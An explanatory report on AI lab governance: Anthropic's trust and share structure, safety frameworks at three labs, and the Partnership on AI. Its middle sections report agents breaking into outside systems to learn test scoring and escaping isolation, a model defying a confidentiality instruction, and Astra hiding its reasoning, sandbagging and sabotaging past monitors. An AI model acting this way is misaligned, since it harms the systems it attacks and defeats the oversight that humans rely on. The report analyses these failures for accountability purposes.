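| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
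| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and a charitable fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share has no fixed number of votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the share's votes adjust so that it always has 50.1% of the total, which means new investors can never dilute it. If the Class A shares had 10 billion votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 12.05 billion.

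According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can normally decide how to vote this share, though some decisions need more than four. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Dario Amodei therefore does not control the company alone, unlike some founders of listed technology companies.

Investors lost influence when Anthropic listed its shares. Before that, they had their own board seat, which Razavi held. Shareholders now elect the directors the trust does not, and the founders have most of the votes. On a seven-member board, the trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose the other three.

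The independent trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors, a requirement meant to limit managers' influence over who joins the board. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

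Shareholders did gain more information, because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus. They can also sue more easily, as OpenAI's shareholders could if OpenAI went public.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit with a public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic warned buyers that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its mission. Reuters still put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, so any discount was small enough for the company to bear.

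### A disputed release, step by step

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with Anthropic's mission. Suppose investors want a new Anthropic model on sale next month, the trustees think it is too dangerous, and the three directors whom the trust did not elect favour release.

Shareholders do not normally vote on products. If investors did force a vote on a resolution urging release, and every Class A share supported it, they would have 49.9%. The trustees have no vote on the release either. Managers would make the decision under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in 2026. If the dispute reached the board, the result would depend on the trust's appointees:

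| The trust's appointees | Against release | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all against | 4 | 3 | Model held back |
| Four, one of them in favour | 3 | 4 | Model released |
| Three, all against, with one seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Chief executive decides, if the earlier tie rule still applies |

With a four-to-three majority, the trust can stop a release that the other three directors support only if all four of its seats are filled and all four appointees agree to stop it. The appointees do not have to agree with the trustees, because a director must weigh the interests of shareholders and of everyone the company affects, and could honestly conclude that the model should be released.

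If one appointee favoured release, the trust could remove that person, but the vote would then be tied, so the trust would also have to elect a replacement. The removal might take days if the trustees agreed, but finding a suitable director could take months, as it did after Kreps left. By then customers might already be using the model. The trustees could avoid most of this delay by keeping a list of people ready to serve.

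Investors might instead try to change the trust's powers. Anthropic's older certificate let a large majority of shareholders do this without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of that certificate, found that one route required 75% of voting power, later raised to 85%, with a separate rule for founders' shares. When loops read the version in force in early October 2026, the override was gone, and he concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

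Since the listing, investors have needed the founders' support to overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Investors could not force the release of the model if the founders sided with the trustees, but the trustees probably could not block it for long if the founders and enough employees wanted it. The trust is therefore a strong protection against outside investors but a much weaker one against the people who run Anthropic.

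### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024. Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion in total, some of it dependent on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The State of AI reports that Google owns about 14% of the company, but this figure is less certain.

Neither had a seat on the board in October 2026, and their Class N shares have no general vote. The shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. These limits are tighter than Microsoft's early terms with OpenAI, which included a right to appoint a director.

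But Microsoft's greatest power over OpenAI came from supplying its computing, and both of Anthropic's big investors also supply Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud business was Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner in May 2026, according to a funding announcement published by GIC, an Anthropic investor. Anthropic must spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google however much computing it uses, according to the Wall Street Journal's figures from a draft prospectus, quoted by thezvi. Amazon's sales to Anthropic will therefore be more than three times the most it could invest in the company.

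Anthropic's cloud agreements come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The payments will probably be lower at first, and revenue has been growing fast, but a company with such large fixed costs has a strong reason to keep releasing models. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford an occasional delay, but a long pause would be much harder.

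### The critics and Anthropic's answer

The longest-running complaint is about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the trust could elect a majority of directors, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms or shown that it could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026 loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which the trust seemed to be a party to and which he thought might bind it to choose directors in certain ways. The prospectus has since addressed much of the first complaint by setting out the founders' powers and the share classes.

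It is not clear that the trust will use its power. It is not publicly known to have removed a director, and no one has reported a vote in which its appointees overruled Anthropic's managers. There may have been no serious disagreement, or the trustees may have settled disagreements privately. Outsiders have more evidence about OpenAI's committee, whose chairman testified that it had delayed models.

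Anthropic responds that the trustees are independent because they have no financial interest in the company, and that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Some evidence supports the claim about the founders. They left OpenAI over safety, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei has also offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But founders can change their minds or be wrong about a model, and independent oversight is most useful in those cases.

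In November 2023, worried investors asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer was less reassuring for anyone who hoped the trust could remove a chief executive whom investors supported. On paper, the trust's four directors could now do so. But they would then face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board, because Anthropic's staff could also leave, and the founders and employees might overrule the trust.

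A paper that Fortune (2026) described before the listing judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, even though it found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The founders' share now better protects the trust from investors, but only while the founders support the trust.

This will change if the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment after another 450 days. The employees' Class E shares end at the same time. The trust would still elect most of the directors, and public shareholders would elect the rest. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all of theirs at a single annual meeting.

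## Safety frameworks at three labs, and how they were applied in 2026

A safety framework is a published policy that names dangerous capabilities, the thresholds at which they matter and the safeguards each threshold requires. Anthropic's managers use one to decide on releases. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks.

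A safety framework lets a lab decide how to handle a dangerous model before building one, when no finished model is waiting to be sold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the labs' policies in 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the policies' shared features. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time.

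### Three policies side by side

The latest versions are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the table and below, a misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developers did not intend.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 |
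| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| One threshold, in substance | People could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, adding to severe harm | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
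| Who decides | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive or a person he designates, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside testing | "Where required or appropriate" | When OpenAI thinks a release needs it and suitable testers are available | Outside review of some risk reports |
| If rivals do less | Version 2.0 made Google's adoption of some measures depend partly on whether others adopted them | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions | Anthropic no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead |

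Google added its threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that April because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for using its products.

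The subject returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI, the framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyber attacks. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the older policy, so the company now works with two overlapping lists of what counts as dangerous.

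OpenAI uses two thresholds for each risk. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it makes an existing kind of attack much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the upper one, Critical, if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must protect against that threat during development, even if it never plans to sell the model, and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

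Managers make the decisions at all three labs. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse the leaders' decision, and its safety committee can halt a release. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations, but the company investigates those reports itself.

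Google DeepMind published the latest version of its Frontier Safety Framework without an announcement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed a stricter security standard and a new set of capability levels. But it found the new governance section thin and concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

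None of the three labs promises to keep its safeguards regardless of what competitors do. A reasonable argument for allowing an exception is that one lab's restraint does little to reduce the danger if another company has released an equally dangerous model without protection. OpenAI sets the clearest limits on this exception. To lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

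That last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. If every careful lab had the same condition, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the least careful developer's.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be the strictest of the three on this point. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place before it released, or even stored, a model that had passed a threshold. It allowed temporary measures if the full safeguards could not be ready immediately. If Anthropic could not secure a model well enough, it was supposed to pause training of other models that were equally or more capable.

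Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models pose and how it is addressing them. In some circumstances it must ask outside experts to review a report and let them see most or all of what it removes from the public version.

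In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years of using it. The thresholds were harder to apply than it had hoped, because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act, so the company could not count on laws to bind its rivals to similar rules. It also thought that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. If careful developers paused while others continued, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models.

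Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that he liked the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. He also saw the change as evidence that society was unprepared for the catastrophic risks of AI.

A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The rewrite made competition part of the main rule, which is a less abrupt change than it looks.

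The change is still a substantial loss. A lab feels the strongest pressure to cut safety work in a close race, which is when Anthropic's promise no longer applies. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Kaplan's argument is strong if Anthropic would have broken the old promise, since governments and customers are better off knowing what the company will really do. But the old promise gave employees and trustees a written rule to cite against a manager who wanted to go ahead, and the new one is much weaker.

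Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. California's law requires large developers to explain major changes to their frameworks, but largely lets them decide what the frameworks contain.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) were probably responsible. The agents had been undergoing a test of their ability to carry out cyber attacks.

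The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, and on a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Transformer described the break-in as cheating, because Hugging Face held the answers to the test. METR investigated for OpenAI and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in the answers.

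The same week, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back another unreleased model over safety concerns. The model had published its test results online, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. There were three victims, and the tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. By then it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

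Other companies have reported similar behaviour, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI's agents also entered US government websites and an Australian health database without permission, and the company apologised for its response to the Australian case. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers.

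These cases exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. The framework applied mainly to deployments, which meant releasing a model to customers or using a significant new agent inside the company. It covered a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggested a severe risk. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability, so the model needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is not obviously either kind of deployment.

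The framework also calls for testers to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. This is sensible, because a refusal to write an attack reveals little about whether the model could write one. But this means the lab runs its least protected model on its most dangerous tasks. OpenAI described in detail how thoroughly to test a model's capabilities but gave much less attention to keeping the test safe.

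OpenAI had warned in the same framework that a model able to get past its isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which were stronger than those on the models its researchers used, would have prevented the attack.

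A critic had pointed to part of this problem in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. The author thought the framework was not much of a commitment without that.

Google had gone a little further in addressing risks inside the lab. Flynn and colleagues said in 2025 that Google DeepMind would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that passed its thresholds for AI research. Those reviews would not necessarily cover a cyber test on a model below the thresholds. Anthropic's February rewrite had thresholds for sabotage and automated research, but no separate one for cyber attacks.

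The definition of severe harm is another limit. A break-in at one company is serious for that company but falls far short of thousands of deaths. Frameworks that deal only with catastrophes can miss smaller failures that might be early signs of one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident in Transformer to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. Aviation regulators would investigate such a crash whether or not the airline planned to sell tickets for that aircraft.

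A model could also interfere with its lab's own research, which would be harder to see. Transformer notes that AI systems increasingly write the code labs use to develop later systems, and that a capable one could falsify a few results or mislead researchers. Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, but sabotage inside a lab might have no outside victim to report it.

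### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

On the night of 6 August, while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, its managers concluded from tests of its next model, Astra, that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

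| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Extra safeguards for a model likely to reach Critical, and a halt to development until a Critical standard existed |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold | No specific rule on pausing after an incident |
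| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | An assessment of the model's capability by the Safety Advisory Group |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work | A judgment that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | Sufficient safeguards during development, but no set response to a failure |
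| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned | Sufficient safeguards before release |

Under the framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on releases and safeguards, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In its announcements, OpenAI attributes the decisions to the company as a whole, without naming who made them or saying whether the group's members disagreed or the board's committee asked for changes.

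The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. If the new monitoring system found a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it was checking.

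It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt. The 2025 framework describes safeguards in detail only for High models. On a strict reading, OpenAI had no Critical standard on 7 August and should have stopped all development of Astra. It stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new controls were the standard the framework required.

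That reply is weaker for 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI described many of those safeguards, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to judge them by. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still planning the update on 18 August, and two weeks later it applied the old thresholds to Astra.

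The evidence for the designation itself was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. With experts directing the assessment, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and used them to build working attacks.

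OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to open it later to more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a model that refused more requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

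### How safe was Astra?

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that testers had disguised or worded to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of the company's tests, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

But Astra was also better at hiding what it was doing. Modern models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI relies on monitors that read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

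The framework covers this case by requiring OpenAI to show that a Critical model's safeguards still work even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI answered that it had seen the problem mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. It also said that monitors reading the model's reasoning would not be enough in future. This answer is reassuring only if Astra's good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations.

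An outside test suggested that it might not. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, tried an early version of Astra in a simulated computer network with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for harmful activity, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. (The Citizen attributes the finding to GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently by mistake.)

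The results are not directly comparable. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model could score worse even if it was no more likely to attempt one. The public version also had safeguards that the version AISI tested did not. Even so, Astra never strayed from its task in OpenAI's test but did so in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. OpenAI had designed its test around an attack it already knew about and had trained Astra specifically to stay within its task.

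The public learned of AISI's results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. A week earlier, OpenAI had added a note to Astra's system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests of a model. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had updated some of its alignment tests and now included Astra's results on the new versions. Revising tests is normal and often improves them, but it can make the evidence OpenAI published with a release out of date within three weeks.

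### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. The August work was meant to prevent this kind of failure. OpenAI stopped that training run, then the training and testing of its most capable models. The stoppage lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, citing OpenAI's later account.

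On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra as its best model yet at staying within its authorised scope.

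The framework did not clearly forbid releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. It allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe by showing, for example, that the model follows instructions, that monitors will catch it if it does not, or that it lacks access to anything it could damage. OpenAI might have tried to release the model with heavier monitoring, as it had partly done with Astra's predecessor. Jain instead described an alignment standard that the model itself had to meet.

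This is the best public example so far of a lab holding back a nearly finished product because of its own tests. OpenAI disappointed developers just before its main developer event, while preparing for a stock market listing. But it also had other reasons to be careful, since its agents had attacked another company in July and escaped again in September, and regulators were taking an interest. A lab with no recent scandal might have applied a less strict standard. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-6.1 Astra for outsiders to judge how badly the model failed.

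### The rules after November

On 18 November, OpenAI set out a broader system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use.

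The most dangerous period for containment is now the first stage, when OpenAI does not yet know how a model will behave. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the same systems. It monitors all internal model use that involves tools. IT Home reports that staff can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

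These rules cover much of what the 2025 framework missed, because they apply to training and testing whether or not OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI says the rules also slow it down, and its competitors have not agreed to accept the same delay. The old clause on rivals could therefore become important. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards when another lab releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it does not cover a rival that only trains its models less carefully.

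Oversight of the new reviews is less definite. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that the board's safety committee may oversee them. Requiring the advisory group's review before each new stage would be stronger, particularly for the research stage, when customers are not yet using the model and cannot notice problems.

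## The Partnership on AI: control, money and results

Each lab writes its own safety framework and decides how to apply it. The Partnership on AI tries to produce shared guidance instead. Six technology companies founded it and soon gave half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry. It is a US charity with more than 150 member organisations, called partners, and had an income of about $9 million in 2024. It has no power over its partners' products, so its guidance has an effect only if companies choose to follow it. Some of those companies also help fund the Partnership and approve its strategy.

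### Six founding companies

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and its DeepMind unit announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were the first co-chairs, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016). The companies said they wanted to develop good practice, help the public understand AI and provide a place to discuss its effects on society.

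Suleyman hoped the Partnership would make it easier for AI teams to learn from one another and for people in other fields to engage with their work. Like the panel of health reviewers he had announced at DeepMind seven months earlier, it invited outsiders to advise and criticise but left every decision about products to the companies. The founders' stated aims did not require them to give up any product or line of research.

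Apple joined the board in January 2017, represented by Tom Gruber, who worked on its Siri assistant. The Partnership treats Apple as a founder and counts Google and DeepMind together, which makes six founding companies.

The 2016 press release said that academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics would be invited onto the board. Six directors from nonprofits joined in 2017, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This turned a group of companies into a multi-stakeholder body.

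ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a summary of the charity's tax returns, lists the directors for 2017, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. OpenAI had no for-profit subsidiary yet, so Amodei apparently held one of the six seats meant to balance the companies. He was not listed for 2018. Nonprofit labs compete with company labs for many of the same researchers, so whether a director came from a nonprofit or a company was only a rough guide to whose interests that director was likely to share.

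OpenAI was also one of the earliest partners. Data & Society, a research institute that joined in May 2017, named OpenAI and the ACLU among the existing partners. New partners that month included Intel, eBay, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The companies were therefore willing to admit organisations that often criticised them.

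### What the board decides

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes bylaws that require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. Google and DeepMind share one seat, alternating each year. This arrangement made more sense when DeepMind was seeking independence than it has since the 2023 merger, but it prevents Alphabet from having two votes.

If the board decides by simple majority, equal numbers give each side a veto. On a board of 12, a proposal needs seven votes, so the six directors on either side would need at least one vote from the other. This is much better for outsiders than an industry body, where they normally have no votes. It also makes the Partnership unlikely to adopt a strategy that all its company directors oppose.

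The balance depends on filling the seats. ProPublica's list for 2018 has six directors who worked for the founding companies and three others. Five votes are a majority on a board of nine, so the companies' directors could have won a vote without outside support. The list may be incomplete, and there is no public record of a vote that split this way. Anthropic's trust had a similar problem in 2026, when an empty seat left it without the majority it was entitled to.

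The board had 17 members in December 2025, so the two sides could not have been equal then either. Members included people from Apple, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, the Brookings Institution and two universities, but no one from Anthropic. The chair was Jerremy Holland of Apple. Horvitz of Microsoft had held the post from 2017 until at least 2023.

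The Partnership's directors approve its overall research plan and strategy but may not decide the findings or recommendations of individual projects. The Partnership says this stops directors from dictating results, even when the results are bad for the founding companies' profits.

The rule protects a project's conclusions better than its choice of subject. A company would not need to change an awkward report if the board had never approved work in that area. In October 2020 Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, was asked about a congressional report that accused Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google of being monopolies. She said the Partnership had neither produced research nor formed a committee on AI's part in concentrating power in technology companies, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). It had recently started an overlapping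 project on sharing the economic gains from AI more widely. There is no evidence that any director had blocked a study of market power, but Amazon, Facebook and Google had founded the Partnership, Apple had joined later, and all four had a stake in its board.

The board must also approve every new partner. Companies therefore have a say in which of their critics can join, although the membership suggests they have not used it to keep critics out. In late 2025 the Partnership on AI announced another source of outside advice, an expert group called the SAIGE Council, which is supposed to support its "Excellence and Independence". The council is advisory, so it does not change who has the votes.

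### Income, spending and staff

The founding companies initially funded the Partnership with multi-year grants. In 2017 and 2018 it took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million, because it was still hiring staff. It then spent more than it received for five years in a row. The figures below come from ProPublica and are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
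|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership's deficits from 2019 to 2023 totaled $7.3 million, more than half of what it had at the end of 2018. In 2024, contributions rose 43% to $8.4 million, and most of its other income was rent. Its net assets at the end of that year equaled about ten months of spending, although donors may have restricted the use of some of them.

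ProPublica's figures do not separate companies' contributions from foundations' grants, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the Partnership's budget would disappear if the companies left, which is what matters most for its independence. The Partnership's governance page lists philanthropic and corporate funders separately but gives no amounts. An earlier version of the page named Ford, Knight, Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures and Sloan as foundation funders. In May 2026 the Partnership received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI, 2026), equivalent to about 6% of its 2024 income.

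Every company that joins makes an annual contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as charitable gifts for general costs, and donors cannot earmark these gifts for particular projects. It says this prevents companies from gaining undue influence over its agenda. In its older FAQ, it called the same payments "membership dues".

The ban on earmarking makes it hard for a company to buy a particular report, but it does less to stop a company from withdrawing its funding because it disliked the last one. Staff who know this might avoid certain subjects without being asked. A published breakdown of funding by donor would help outsiders judge the risk, because losing a donor that provides 2% of the budget matters much less than losing one that provides 20%. The ban also covers only "primary" corporate funding. The Partnership has separately announced a fund with Microsoft to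 support a new group of AI experts, so companies can evidently also give money for specific purposes.

The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, appears to list 38 employees and ten voting directors, all independent. On this form, "independent" mostly means that the charity does not employ the director or do significant business with the director's family, so a director whose employer funds the charity can still qualify.

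The Partnership spent $5.3 million on pay in 2024, 64% of its spending. ProPublica names 18 employees who earned more than $140,000 that year, so a large part of the budget goes to a fairly small number of experienced people. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), 79% of spending went to programmes, research and policy. These figures are normal for a research charity, but the organisation is tiny compared with the companies it hopes to influence. Its whole 2024 budget would have covered about two hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

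### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership's guidance on synthetic media is its best-documented attempt to change what companies do. Synthetic media are pictures, sound or video made or altered, usually with AI, and often realistic. The Partnership first brought a group together to discuss them in May 2019, when convincing fakes were still fairly rare.

The Partnership drafted the guidance between January 2022 and January 2023. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. More than 50 organisations took part, including start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations, universities and human rights groups. The Partnership also invited public comments. WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to use video as evidence, was involved from the start. Its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) says WITNESS tried to make the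 text reflect threats that at-risk communities around the world had identified.

The Partnership's staff had the final say on the framework's wording, and in *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* the Partnership describes itself as the "primary arbiter" of the language. It deliberately limited policymakers' role in the drafting. Several of the organisations that would have to apply the framework helped to shape it, but the companies did not write it alone.

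The framework launched in February 2023 with ten supporters: Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and the synthetic media companies D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. Google, Meta, Microsoft and five others joined later.

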